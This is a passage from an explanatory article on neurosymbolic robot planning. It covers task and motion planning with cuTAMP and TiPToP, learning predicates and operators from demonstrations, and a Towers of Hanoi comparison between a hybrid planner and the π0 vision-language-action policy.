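A sequence *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ solves the problem if the preconditions of each *a*ᵢ hold in *s*ᵢ₋₁ and every statement in *G* holds in *s*ₙ.

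This notation saves the programmer from listing every possible state. The survey *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) describes a small kitchen with one robot, a pizza, a book and four locations. Five variables, with 19 possible values between them, combine into 600 states, and the number of states grows exponentially as variables are added. Five operators cover all the legal changes because each specifies only what it alters.

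Operators of this kind leave out geometry. TiPToP's planner, cuTAMP, puts it back in by giving each operator constraints on continuous quantities as well as preconditions. Its two main operators, as Shen, Garrett and colleagues (2024) give them in *Differentiable GPU-Parallelized Task and Motion Planning*, are these:

| | Pick(*obj*, *g*, *p*, *q*) | Place(*obj*, *g*, *p*, *surf*, *q*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
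| Constraints | Kin(*q*, *obj*, *g*, *p*), Grasp(*obj*, *g*), CFreeHold(*obj*, *g*, *q*) | Kin(*q*, *obj*, *g*, *p*), StablePlace(*obj*, *p*, *surf*), CFreePlace(*obj*, *p*) |
| Preconditions | HandEmpty, AtConf(*q*), AtPlacement(*obj*, *p*) | Holding(*obj*, *g*), AtConf(*q*) |
| Statements added | Holding(*obj*, *g*) | HandEmpty, AtPlacement(*obj*, *p*), On(*obj*, *surf*) |
| Statements deleted | HandEmpty, AtPlacement(*obj*, *p*) | Holding(*obj*, *g*) |

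Here *g* is a grasp, *p* is the object's position and orientation, *q* is the robot's joint positions (its configuration) and *surf* is a surface. AtConf(*q*) means the arm is in configuration *q*. Kin requires that configuration *q* put the gripper exactly where it must be to hold an object at *p* with grasp *g*. Grasp requires *g* to be a valid way of holding the object. CFreeHold and CFreePlace rule out collisions, and StablePlace requires the object to rest stably on the surface. Two more operators move the arm: MoveFree with the gripper empty, and MoveHold with the gripper holding an object.

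### Why the short plan fails

cuTAMP starts with a symbolic search for plan skeletons, which are sequences of actions with the numbers left blank. The shortest skeleton for the left packet is

MoveFree(*q*₀, ?*q*₁, ?*τ*₁) → Pick(crackers, ?*g*, *p*₀, ?*q*₁) → MoveHold(crackers, ?*g*, ?*q*₁, ?*q*₂, ?*τ*₂) → Place(crackers, ?*g*, ?*p*₁, tray, ?*q*₂)

A question mark indicates a value the planner still has to find, and *τ* is a trajectory. The plan is symbolically valid because the gripper is empty, the packet is at *p*₀, and the last action makes On(crackers, tray) true. But with the can where it is, no value of ?*g* satisfies both Grasp and CFreeHold for the packet, because every grasp would make the gripper collide with the can.

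A longer skeleton begins by picking up the can and placing it at some new position ?*p*₂ on the table, then continues as before. The collision test on the packet is the same as in the short plan, but the planner can now choose a ?*p*₂ that leaves room for the fingers, so the longer plan works. The planner moves the can because the shorter plan has no solution and Pick and Place apply to any movable object, so nobody had to write a rule about moving obstacles.

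The full task and motion planning (TAMP) problem is therefore to find a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and a list of numbers *x* (all the grasps, placements, configurations and trajectories) such that the sequence is a valid symbolic plan and

*J*_c(*x*) ≤ ε_c for every constraint *c* of every action

*J*_c measures how badly *x* violates the constraint. For Kin, it is the distance between the gripper's current position and the position required for the grasp. ε_c is a small tolerance.

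Choosing the actions first and working out the numbers afterwards is simpler, but it is safe only if every symbolic plan has a physical solution, which is rarely true in practice. Shakey worked this way, and as Garrett and colleagues point out, it had no way to look for another high-level plan if the movements turned out to be impossible. Three objects may not fit in the box, or the only grasp that gets a pot off its shelf may be useless for setting it down on the stove. In the second example, the choices are closely linked because the same *g* appears in both Pick and Place. On the cracker table, the can's new position also has to clear the packet and stay out of the way at the tray. Language models that plan in words face the same problem. According to Song and colleagues, their plans can make sense as sentences and still be physically infeasible.

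If the planner does the geometry first instead, it faces infinitely many grasps and placements, and it can't tell which ones matter without a sequence of actions. Some TAMP systems sample a set of values first and then search for a plan that uses them, but they have to sample more whenever the search fails. A motion planner also can't treat the whole scene as one large machine to move from one arrangement to another, because the robot has to go to a can and take hold of it before moving it. Practical TAMP systems therefore alternate between searching for actions and searching for geometric values, or combine the two searches.

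### Thousands of guesses at once

For each skeleton, cuTAMP fills in the blanks with thousands of sets of guesses, each called a particle. It first samples a grasp, then uses inverse kinematics to calculate joint angles that bring the gripper to it, because joint angles chosen at random have zero chance of putting the gripper exactly on a grasp.

Most particles still break some constraint at this point. An optimiser therefore adjusts them to reduce

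𝒥(*x*) = Σ_c λ_c *J*_c(*x*) + Σ_k λ_k *C*_k(*x*)

The first sum covers the violated constraints, the second covers costs such as path length, and the λs are weights. The cost functions are smooth enough that the computer can calculate which small change in each number would lower 𝒥. A graphics processor does this for all the particles at once. Each particle normally keeps its initial grasp while the placements and joint angles shift, so the variety of grasps comes from the number of particles. A particle counts as a solution only if every constraint is within its tolerance at the end.

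This is gradient descent, the same method that trains a VLA, but here the computer adjusts a plan for one scene without changing any network's weights.

In one simulated test, Shen and colleagues had cuTAMP pack five Tetris-like blocks into a tight space. With 4,096 particles of 90 numbers each, sampling without optimisation failed in all 50 attempts. cuTAMP succeeded in all 50, taking about 12 seconds on average, although only a tiny fraction of its particles satisfied every constraint.

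cuTAMP also uses the early particles to help decide which skeleton to try first. It counts how many particles satisfy each constraint and heavily penalises any skeleton with a constraint that no particle satisfies. In another test, the robot had to put books on a shelf with an obstacle in the way. It could squeeze the books in without moving the obstacle, but the counts led cuTAMP to favour plans that removed the obstacle first.

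The same operators can lead to different plans on different robots. In a button-pressing test, a Franka arm couldn't reach one of the buttons, so the planner had it grip a stick near the end and press the button with that. A UR5 arm could reach all the buttons directly, so its plan didn't use the stick. Both robots used the same symbols, and their plans differed only because of the Kin constraint.

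### From a plan to a moving arm

A solved particle fixes where the arm must be at each grasp and placement but not how it gets from one to the next. That is the job of motion planning, which Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) review in *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*. The usual trick is to describe the arm as a single point in a space with one dimension per joint, called the configuration space. Obstacles become forbidden regions in this space, and the rest is free space, *C*_free. The planner looks for a path σ with

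σ(0) = *q*_start, σ(*T*) = *q*_goal, and σ(*t*) in *C*_free for every *t* in between

The can is a simple cylinder, but no simple formula describes which combinations of joint angles would make a seven-jointed arm hit it. TiPToP uses a program called cuRobo to find the paths and assign speeds to them. Neural networks can also do this, often faster, but Soleymanzadeh and colleagues report that they tend to struggle in settings unlike their training data. One reason is that moving an obstacle slightly can change the configuration space a great deal.

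Convex hulls are often larger than the objects they represent, so two objects standing side by side may overlap in the model before the robot moves, and a strict planner would find no legal first move. Shen and colleagues made TiPToP ignore such overlaps until it moves one of the objects, try more paths, and relax its collision thresholds if it still finds no valid path. These repairs are sensible, but a plan can now pass the final check and still bring the arm closer to an object than the original rules allowed.

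Finally, a controller calculates the motor torques that keep each joint on schedule. Shen and colleagues wrote their own because the available open-source controllers were not precise enough. It keeps the gripper within about 5 millimetres of the planned path at high speed. But it tracks only the joints, so if the packet of crackers slips as the arm lifts it, the arm still moves to the tray and opens its empty gripper there. Shakey had a program that monitored the progress of its plans, but TiPToP does not. Its designers kept the first version simple to see how far a robot could get by planning once, and they propose rerunning perception and planning after each object.

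### What the planner guarantees

Any plan that cuTAMP returns has passed every symbolic and numerical test in the model, except those the engineers have relaxed. Shen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the algorithm is probabilistically complete. This means that if a solution exists with at least a little room for error, this version will find one in finite time with probability 1.

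The argument is short. The search eventually reaches every skeleton, including one that works. Suppose a random particle for that skeleton has a chance ρ of being a solution. The chance that *N* independent particles all miss is

(1 − ρ)^*N*

which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, provided that ρ is greater than zero. How fast it shrinks is another matter. With 4,096 particles and ρ = 0.001, the chance of missing is under 2%. With ρ = 0.000001, it is more than 99%. The proof says nothing about how long a person would have to wait, and TiPToP had a time limit of 30 to 60 seconds in its tests. Nor can an algorithm of this kind prove that a task is impossible. It just goes on failing to find a plan.

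A more serious limit is that both results concern the model, which may not match the real scene. The survey by Garrett and colleagues lists the assumptions behind standard TAMP: every action has exactly its stated effects, the planner has the complete state of the world, and all objects are rigid with known shapes. On a real table, a can may roll and a soft packet may bend. The robot is therefore guaranteed to reach *G* only if the scene matches the model and each action has the effects its operator specifies. Even then, *G* may be the wrong goal if the vision-language model misread the instruction.

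Mistakes in the operators can also produce plans that fail. In the simplified listing above, Pick does not delete On(*obj*, *surf*). A planner using those two operators as printed could therefore accept a plan that puts one packet on a tray and then removes it to make room for another, because the model would still count both as being there.

Conditional guarantees are still useful because when a checked plan fails, at least one of its assumptions must have been false. Engineers can look for it in the depth map, the shapes, the goal, the operators or the grip. An end-to-end policy has no such list to check. Researchers have also worked on planners that handle uncertainty by planning over a range of possible states rather than a single one. Such a planner could move the camera for a better look before reaching for anything. Shen and colleagues list this among their future plans for TiPToP.

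### Learned skills under a planner

TiPToP computes nearly all its movements from geometry. To add a new kind of action, its designers supply predicates, an operator and a controller. They added whiteboard wiping in under a day, with the predicates IsEraser and IsCleaned, the operator Wipe, and a controller that makes back-and-forth strokes over the writing. Wipe requires the robot to be holding an eraser, so the planner inserts a Pick action without further programming.

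Back-and-forth strokes are easy to program, but folding a shirt is not. The alternative is to keep the planner and let a trained network carry out each action. It could be a diffusion policy, a network trained on demonstrations that turns random noise into a burst of movement much as π0's action expert does, or it could be a full VLA. *NS-VLA* (2026) writes the division as

π(*u*ₜ, *A*ₜ | *H*ₜ) = π_high(*u*ₜ | *H*ₜ) × π_low(*A*ₜ | *u*ₜ, *H*ₜ)

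*H*ₜ is everything the robot has observed so far, *u*ₜ is the current symbolic step, such as picking up the can, and *A*ₜ is a chunk of motor commands. The first factor selects the step and the second carries it out. If the whole task is a single step, the formula describes an ordinary VLA.

A learned skill's main advantage is that it can use feedback during the movement to correct its grip as the packet shifts, which a trajectory computed in advance cannot do. The main drawback is that the planner can no longer check the movement beforehand, as it does for a computed Pick by using the constraints to test whether the fingers will fit. Instead, it relies on the operator's effects, which for a learned Pick are predictions based on the network's past behavior. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) notes that in most such hybrids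 the symbolic layer sits outside the controller, which remains a black box.

When a symbolic planner directs learned skills, failures tend to occur in the skills. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), a robot of this kind solved tasks that included the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs. It failed only when a skill did not have its expected effect, never because of faulty reasoning. However, the Towers of Hanoi strongly favours symbolic reasoning because it has a few exact rules.

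One remedy is to check the result of each skill before starting the next. Suppose each of the six picks and places in the longer crackers plan works 95% of the time. Without checks, the whole plan works about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). If the robot detects every failure and can retry each failed step once, the plan works about 98.5% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent, that the second try is as likely to work as the first, and that the checks are never wrong. Errors in the checks, such as a camera system registering a packet beside the tray as being on it, would reduce the gain.

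*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) builds such checks into a task graph. Each node specifies an instruction, who should carry it out (the robot, a person or another machine), and visible conditions for starting, success and failure. It also records the step's current status. A separate memory records what has happened. The graph determines which steps are allowed next, a fine-tuned π0.5 performs the robot's steps, and the system uses cameras to check the outcome. In one example, the robot uncovers a marked board and waits for a person to spray it. Once the cameras detect the spray, the graph allows the robot to start wiping.

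Chavan and colleagues have not yet tested the complete system. Their first experiment compared ways of showing a VLA where to put surgical instruments. They trained π0.5 on 231 demonstrations of a seven-step procedure and scored five of the steps. The robot succeeded in all 25 trials when a coloured ring was drawn around the relevant place in the image, and in 20 of 25 without the ring. In all five failures, it put the instrument in the wrong container. But the instruction in both cases mentioned only a "highlighted" destination, so a robot without the ring had no way to tell which container was meant. On the two steps that depended on this, it was right 5 times out of 10, which is what guessing would give. A third version, which had learned during training to attend to the relevant place and was given the words "left" or "right", also succeeded in all 25 trials. The experiment shows that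 π0.5 can follow the ring, but it doesn't test the graph.

A task graph also involves less planning than TiPToP. If whoever wrote the graph did not foresee a can in front of the packet, the graph may have no node for moving the can. *GraSP-VLA* (2025) has a similar limit. It maps symbolic actions to a bank of VLA policies and checks each action's preconditions before running the policy. If they do not hold, it goes on to the next policy, and it has no solver that could search for an action to make them true.

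A robot can use computed movement for some parts of a task and learned movement for others. *SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical motion planner to move the arm through open space and runs a VLA only for grasping and placing. This is meant to save time, because a VLA is slow when it has to compute every centimetre of a long movement. The system is modular but not neurosymbolic, because its planner works with paths rather than predicates.

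Shen and colleagues would like to add learned skills to TiPToP, such as opening drawers, folding and handling cables. For each skill, the planner would need an operator with preconditions and effects. These are fairly easy to write for Pick because they follow from the geometry of a gripper and an object. For a network that folds shirts, someone would first have to find out which shirts it can fold, from which starting positions, and what state it leaves them in.

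## Where do the symbols come from, and must people write them?

The folded shirt points to the main objection to neurosymbolic robots, which is that somebody has to choose the predicates and operators, and the robot can't plan around a distinction its vocabulary lacks. A jar of sauce is a simpler example. On(lid, jar) is true whether the lid is fully tight, a quarter-turn short of tight, or only resting on the glass. A planner with no other predicate for lids treats these as the same state, and may have the robot lay the jar on its side in a shopping bag. An engineer could add Tight(lid), but would then have to decide how tight is tight enough. The shirt is harder because it can be half folded in countless ways, and no obvious list of statements separates the half-folded shirts a robot can finish from those it has to shake out and start again.

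An end-to-end policy isn't limited by such a list, although it may also not have learned the difference between a tight lid and a loose one. Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge applies to hybrids as long as people have to extend the vocabulary by hand for every new kind of task. The claim that hybrids will keep competing therefore depends a good deal on whether robots can acquire symbols themselves.

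### The cost of writing them by hand

Shen and colleagues added the whiteboard-wiping skill to TiPToP in under a day, which gives an idea of how much work a new skill takes. Besides adding the two predicates, the operator and the controller, they only had to extend the vision-language model's prompt so that the model could use the new predicates in goals. The robot could then follow the instruction "erase the whiteboard and put everything into the bowl", which combines the new skill with existing ones.

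At one skill a day, a single engineer could add about 200 in a working year. That is probably optimistic, because Shen and colleagues already knew the system well and wiping is an easy skill to program. The work per skill may also grow with the vocabulary. Under the STRIPS convention, a statement stays true unless an operator deletes it, so an engineer who adds IsCleaned must check whether any existing action can make the whiteboard dirty again. With five operators, this takes minutes. With 200 operators and 200 predicates, there are 40,000 pairs. Most are irrelevant, but each relevant pair the engineer overlooks leaves an error in the planner's model.

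### Deriving symbols from skills

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (2014), proposed deriving the symbols from the robot's existing skills. Their method takes those skills, with data from running them, and produces a set of symbols that a program can convert into PDDL.

Their longer paper, *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), treats planning as a calculation with sets of physical states. Let Pre(*a*) be the set of states in which skill *a* works, and let Im(*Z*, *a*) be the set of states it may end in if the robot starts somewhere in *Z*. If *Z*₀ contains every state the robot might be in now, the plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ works when, for every step,

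*Z*ᵢ₋₁ ⊆ Pre(*a*ᵢ), with *Z*ᵢ = Im(*Z*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ)

and the final set *Z*ₙ lies inside the goal. The planner needs symbols for these sets and nothing else. Konidaris and colleagues proved that symbols for preconditions and effects are both necessary and sufficient for this kind of planning. They are necessary because, if a skill works in one state and fails in another, a planner that describes both states identically will be wrong about one of them. They are sufficient because any finer distinction would make no difference to whether the plan works.

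This determines how tight the lid has to be. If the robot has a skill for carrying jars on their side, Pre(Carry) contains the lids that don't leak, and Tight(lid) becomes false at the point where the jar would spill during Carry. A nearly tight lid needs its own symbol only if some skill treats it differently.

It also weakens the objection about shirts. The vocabulary has to describe only the points where the robot switches from one skill to another. If one learned skill folds the whole shirt, its network can work from the camera images, and none of the half-folded states needs a name. The objection still applies when the robot might have to switch skills at almost any moment, for instance if a child keeps taking the shirt and giving it back in a different tangle.

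The method requires the robot to have the skills already and to run them many times to find out where they work. The learned symbols are tied to the current task, which *Learning Portable Representations* identifies as another major shortcoming. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that groups objects by how skills affect them, which would let a symbol learned on one jar apply to the next.

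New skills also require new symbols. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes a cycle in which the robot learns skills, builds symbols for planning with them, learns higher-level skills in terms of those symbols, and repeats. Each round gives the robot a more abstract set of actions and states.

### Learning operators and predicates from demonstrations

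Researchers on bilevel planning, which combines symbolic and geometric search much as TiPToP does, start from demonstrations.

If the predicates are known, the operators are fairly easy to learn. Software divides each demonstration into skills and evaluates every predicate before and after each skill. Statements that change become the skill's effects, and statements that were true before every successful run become its preconditions. This method can produce too many preconditions or too few. If the packet of crackers happened to stand upright in every demonstration of Pick, Upright(packet) becomes a precondition, and the planner can't generate a plan to pick up a packet that has fallen over. If the software misclassifies an empty gripper as full before even one Pick, HandEmpty is left out of the preconditions, and a plan may include picking something up while the robot is already holding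 something.

In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022), Silver, Chitnis and colleagues describe a program that chooses its own predicates. It starts with only those needed to state the goals. In each round, it adds the candidate from a large pool that most improves a score. The score depends on whether a planner using those predicates would reproduce the demonstrated plans, and on how much it would have to search. In an example with blocks, the program first adds a predicate that amounts to Holding, which rules out plans that stack a block without picking it up. Two rounds later it adds one that amounts to HandEmpty, and planning succeeds.

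The candidates in that work were short formulas over object features such as position. Athalye and colleagues point out that these formulas require a hand-made, noiseless description of every object, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

### A graph and a logic solver

Pierrick Lorang and colleagues do without a pool of candidates. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, they infer the predicates from the pattern of possible moves:

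1. The system receives demonstrations of single skills, each with a picture from before and after. A person gives each demonstration a label, such as MOVE.
2. The person compares the pictures and marks those that show the same state. Each state becomes a node in a graph, and each demonstration becomes a labelled arrow between two nodes.
3. A program merges redundant nodes. Two nodes are equivalent if they have arrows with the same labels leading to nodes that are themselves equivalent. This relation is called a bisimulation.
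4. A logic solver searches for the simplest set of predicates, operators and objects that would generate exactly this graph, and a script writes the result in PDDL.

The solver's predicates have no names. For the Towers of Hanoi it found two, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and one operator. A person reading the result can work out that *p*₁(*x*, *y*) means *x* is on *y*, *p*₁(*x*, *x*) means nothing is on top of *x*, and *p*₂ compares sizes. The solver saved a predicate by using *p*₁ for two ideas. People can inspect its model, but reading it takes some effort.

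The domains it learned were small:

| Domain | Predicates | Operators | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nut assembly | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Towers of Hanoi | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Kitchen | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Forklift with several pallets | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Solving the nut-assembly domain took no measurable time, while the kitchen, with just one more object, took on the order of a day. This slowdown is less of a problem when a task only adds more objects of the same kind, because a domain learned on three discs also covers seven. It would matter a lot for a real kitchen with dozens of kinds of object and appliance.

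Once the operators exist, the system trains a diffusion policy for each one and shows that policy only the objects whose state the operator changes. In a stacking task, five demonstrations were enough for nearly 100% success. The method in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) also learns symbols and skills together from raw demonstrations. According to Lorang and colleagues, methods that find predicates by clustering still need 50 or more demonstrations.

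People still have to label the skills and match pictures. Neither task requires knowledge of planning, but the method also assumes that the graph is complete and free of errors. For three discs and three pegs, a complete graph has 27 states. All the experiments were in simulation, and a script performed the demonstrations.

The graph's arrows also contain information about the rules. The solver can infer that a large disc may not go on a smaller one because no arrow represents that move, so whoever supplied the arrows had already applied the rule. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) later used the method with camera images and 50 stacking demonstrations, none of which showed the whole puzzle. Nobody had to write the rules in PDDL, but people still had to label the training data and supply the feasible transitions between stacking tasks, from which the rules could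 be inferred.

### Predicates from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can suggest predicates in ordinary words, giving a robot a far larger vocabulary than any engineer would write out. Athalye and colleagues' system, pix2pred, takes a handful of demonstrations, each a series of pictures with the name of the skill performed between one picture and the next. From these, the model proposes statements that might matter, such as NoObjectsOnTop(table). In most of their domains it proposed over 100 distinct predicates. The model then labels each one true, false or unknown in every picture, and a search like Silver and colleagues' keeps the few that help with planning.

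The search was essential. With all the candidates left in, the system learned operators that fitted only the demonstrations, and it failed entirely. Letting the model choose the predicates also did worse, because it kept redundant ones, such as both Cooked(patty) and Raw(patty) in a burger-making simulation.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. They recorded first-person video of people giving six demonstrations of cleaning up and ten of operating a juicer. The new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, rooms and goals. In one, the robot had to tip an eraser out of a bin, wipe a table with it and put it back. The system produced a correct plan in all 15 cleaning trials and 10 of the 15 juicing trials. A vision-language model that planned directly, with the same demonstrations in its prompt, produced correct plans in 11 and 5. There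 were only three trials per task, so these numbers are a rough guide.

One of the predicates pix2pred found for cleaning was IsEraser, which Shen and colleagues wrote by hand for TiPToP. The two research groups overlap, so the comparison is fair, and it shows that learning saves people from writing the predicate and the operator. In both cases people supplied the wiping controller, which is arguably the larger part of the job. For pix2pred, Athalye and colleagues also provided the goal predicates, a name for every skill, demonstrations already divided into skills, and a description that uniquely identified each relevant object. They produced these descriptions manually for the real robot and found that doing so could be time-consuming.

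### Training the judge

In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose predicates and train separate networks to classify whether each one holds. For each predicate, the language model also assigns every skill +1 if the skill makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. For HandEmpty, Pick gets −1, Place gets +1 and pushing a box gets 0.

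These numbers are enough to train a classifier without anyone labelling a picture. The loss is

ℒ = ℒ_zero + ℒ_one

ℒ_zero penalises the classifier if its output changes during a skill marked 0. ℒ_one penalises it if the output fails to switch in the right direction during a skill marked +1 or −1. If the language model wrongly gave both Pick and Place −1, the state between them would have to be both false, because Pick has just ended, and true, because Place is about to begin. No classifier can satisfy both conditions, so the loss stays high. The system turns the loss into a score, and the language model revises its guess.

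*Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) describes an earlier system that also learned neural predicates but searched for the effects without a language model. On a simulated task with tools, both systems succeeded every time, but the search took 12.5 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for Wang and colleagues' version. Revising the language model's draft also matters. Averaged over four simulated domains, success on test tasks was 25% with a single draft and 94% with the full procedure.

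The planner also needed more than the STRIPS format allows. A robot should wipe a table only when no toys are left on it, but no single action reliably clears the table, because removing a toy does so only if it is the last one. The planner therefore tracks each toy separately and recalculates after every step whether the table is clear.

### What a misjudged predicate costs

A planner must first describe the scene, and each statement in that description can be wrong. With seven objects, the predicate On(*a*, *b*) alone produces 42 statements. If a classifier judges each statement correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 42 right in only about 66% of scenes. Many errors do no harm, but a single wrong value for HandEmpty can ruin a plan.

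Wang and colleagues used photographs of two real tabletop tasks to measure the damage. They gave pix2pred the correct predicates, so the vision-language model only had to judge whether they held, and then supplied some of the correct judgements too. The table shows how often each system produced a workable plan on test scenes.

| Source of the judgements | Table cleaning | Cluttered retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
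| Vision-language model | 33% | 18% |
| Vision-language model, with some correct answers supplied | 73% | 87% |
| Wang and colleagues' trained classifiers | 92% | 98% |

A typical mistake was confusing an object inside the box with one hidden behind the box. The comparison somewhat favours Wang and colleagues. They trained their classifiers on 20 demonstrations per task, ran pix2pred without prompts tailored to the scenes, and used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to judge predicates. A newer model may well do better. But Athalye and colleagues found the same weakness in their own system, where every failure on the real robot came from a misjudged predicate rather than a bad set of operators.

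Trained classifiers reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Wang and colleagues tested their system on a physical arm, giving 1 point for success on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. It averaged 0.78 on table cleaning and 0.87 on retrieval, while a person choosing the skills for the same robot scored 0.87 and 0.95. The system's remaining failures came mostly from misjudged predicates in states unlike the training data, where end-to-end policies also tend to fail.

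Some predicates can't be checked with a camera. A nearly tight lid looks like a tight one, and the cap on an engine looks the same before and after an oil change. *PDDL-ART* (2026) deals with the second case by adding a predicate, IsOpenedOnce(cap), that records whether the cap has been opened, so that the robot can't count the job as done before starting it. Its six scenarios, four of them in engine maintenance, also test whether a vision-language model can recognise that a predicate isn't visible and call another tool to check it.

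### Growing a vocabulary

In experiments by Lorang, Athalye, Wang and their colleagues, the robot learned its predicates from one batch of demonstrations and then worked with a fixed set. A household robot would have to keep adding to them. *TANDEM* (2026) describes a way to do this when a plan needs an action the robot lacks. If the robot has to put bread in a closed box and has no operator for opening things, a vision-language model writes the predicate IsOpen(*x*), defined as "*x* is open", and an operator that achieves it. A person carries out that operator by opening the box by remote control, and the demonstrations are then used to fine-tune a VLA. The predicates and operators missing from the planner therefore determine which data people collect.

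This is a sensible division of labour, and it suggests that producing new words is now the easy part. Each word still needs a reliable test of whether it applies and a skill that can make it true. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) addresses the second need by training skills to achieve given symbolic effects. Its stated long-term aim is a robot that continually uses symbols to learn skills and skills to learn symbols.

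Scale is also a problem. Athalye and colleagues report that their search can take many seconds to score one set of predicates, and that it slows down as demonstrations and candidates accumulate. At ten seconds per set, choosing five predicates from 100 candidates takes about 80 minutes. Repeating that whenever the robot meets something new would soon become impractical, so a robot with a growing vocabulary needs a way to revise part of its model without relearning all of it.

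Several papers from 2026 address parts of this problem, including *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention*, *SCOPE*, on evolving symbols in open-ended environments, and *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*. The physical robots that Athalye's and Wang's groups tested had two task domains each, and people had chosen their skills in advance. Neither group tried to show a robot adding predicates, operators and skills for months in an ordinary home. A planner would need to do roughly that to get past level 2 on Wang and Sun's scale.

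## What happens when both kinds of robot are given the same tasks?

The claim that hybrids compete with end-to-end policies today is much easier to test than the claim that a robot can keep extending its own vocabulary, which would take a long experiment to show.

Two groups compared hybrids with VLAs in 2026. Duggan and colleagues, in a paper at the robotics conference ICRA, gave one of each the same puzzle in simulation. Shen and colleagues gave TiPToP, a hybrid, and π0.5-DROID, a VLA, a range of tabletop tasks, mostly on physical arms. The hybrid won both times, but it is hard to tell how much of each win came from the symbols, because the hybrid also moved blocks more reliably in the puzzle and had a better system for interpreting instructions on the tabletop.

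### Towers of Hanoi

The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a larger disc may never go on a smaller one. Duggan and colleagues replaced the discs with blocks and the pegs with flat areas so that a simulated arm could handle them more easily. The tower starts on the left and has to end up on the right. The shortest solution for *n* blocks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three blocks and 15 for four.

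The hybrid was Lorang and colleagues' system, which learns its operators from labelled demonstrations. The Tufts-led team added networks that estimate the blocks' positions from two camera images. For each game, a person specifies the starting state and the goal.

The team compared the neurosymbolic system with π0, the predecessor of π0.5. π0 received images from the same two cameras, and its only instruction was "Play Towers of Hanoi". To separate planning from movement, the team also fine-tuned a second copy of π0 to follow single steps, such as picking up the red block. In the tests, this copy received the steps of a correct plan one at a time, each only after it had completed the previous one.

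A script generated all the demonstrations. Each copy of π0 trained on 300 episodes, half of them complete games with three of the four blocks and half starting from other legal positions. The hybrid had only its 50 stacking demonstrations, but these came with human labels and transitions that contained information about the rules. π0 had to infer the rules from pictures and movements.

### How small errors add up

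A long game punishes clumsiness. If each move succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of getting through *n* moves is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

This is the score to expect from a robot that always chooses the right move and sometimes fumbles it. Duggan and colleagues measured single moves separately, so the formula can be compared with the full games:

| | Single move | Three blocks, predicted | Three blocks, observed | Four blocks, predicted | Four blocks, observed |
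| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 with one command | 87% | 38% | 34% | 12% | 0% |
| π0 with a correct plan | 59.6% | 3% | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 99% | 93% | 95% | 86% | 78% |

For three blocks, the predictions are close to the results. A robot that understood the puzzle perfectly but fumbled one move in eight would have scored about as badly as π0. Most of the gap between 34% and 95% may therefore come from differences in how reliably the robots pick and place blocks, and little from reasoning. The team also attributes π0's failures mainly to poor execution, since it often retried a missed grasp but repeatedly failed to reach the right position.

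The close match is partly luck, because π0's failures were not spread evenly over the game. A three-block game has 14 steps, counting picks and places separately, and many runs failed within the first four. Those that got further mostly finished, whereas the formula predicts that about half of them would fail later. Something about particular runs, perhaps the choice of blocks or their exact positions, seems to have determined the outcome early. But the pattern also suggests that π0's weakness was in execution, because a policy that usually completes the last five moves has learned the order of the moves.

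π0 may also have moved less precisely than it could have. The official fine-tuning software converted absolute positions into relative movements by default, and the team's data already consisted of relative movements. They kept the default and report that switching it off did not qualitatively change the results. Even a modest improvement would matter here, because a policy that completed 95% of single moves would be expected to win about 70% of three-block games.

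The sample is also small, so a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence that one system is better than the other. The reported values are averages over 50 test runs, but 50 runs cannot produce a score of exactly 95%, so the number of runs behind the hybrid's score is unclear.

### Correct plans and no wins

The copy of π0 that received correct plans never completed a game. It succeeded at 59.6% of individual moves, so it would be expected to win only one or two three-block games in 50, and a score of zero is unsurprising. Oddly, step-by-step instructions made it much worse at single moves than the copy given one vague command.

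Duggan and colleagues had not expected this, because the original work on π0 found that dividing a task into steps helped. They checked that the plans were valid and that the plans used only commands from the training data. They suggest that each command covered many situations, which made the movements less precise, while the other copy partly memorised the three-block game.

This result is also a problem for hybrids that use a VLA to carry out a planner's steps, because a correct plan is of little use if the robot's skills fail four times in ten.

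To work, this arrangement would also need a source of plans. The Tufts-led team gave GPT-5 the rules and pictures of the start and the goal. In 50 attempts, it wrote 42 optimal plans and eight invalid ones, taking about a minute for each. Two much smaller open models never wrote a valid plan.

### What the fourth block adds

Clumsiness does not explain the four-block result. With an 87% success rate per move, the first copy of π0 should have won about six of 50 games. It won none and completed an average of 2.5% of the task, less than one pick.

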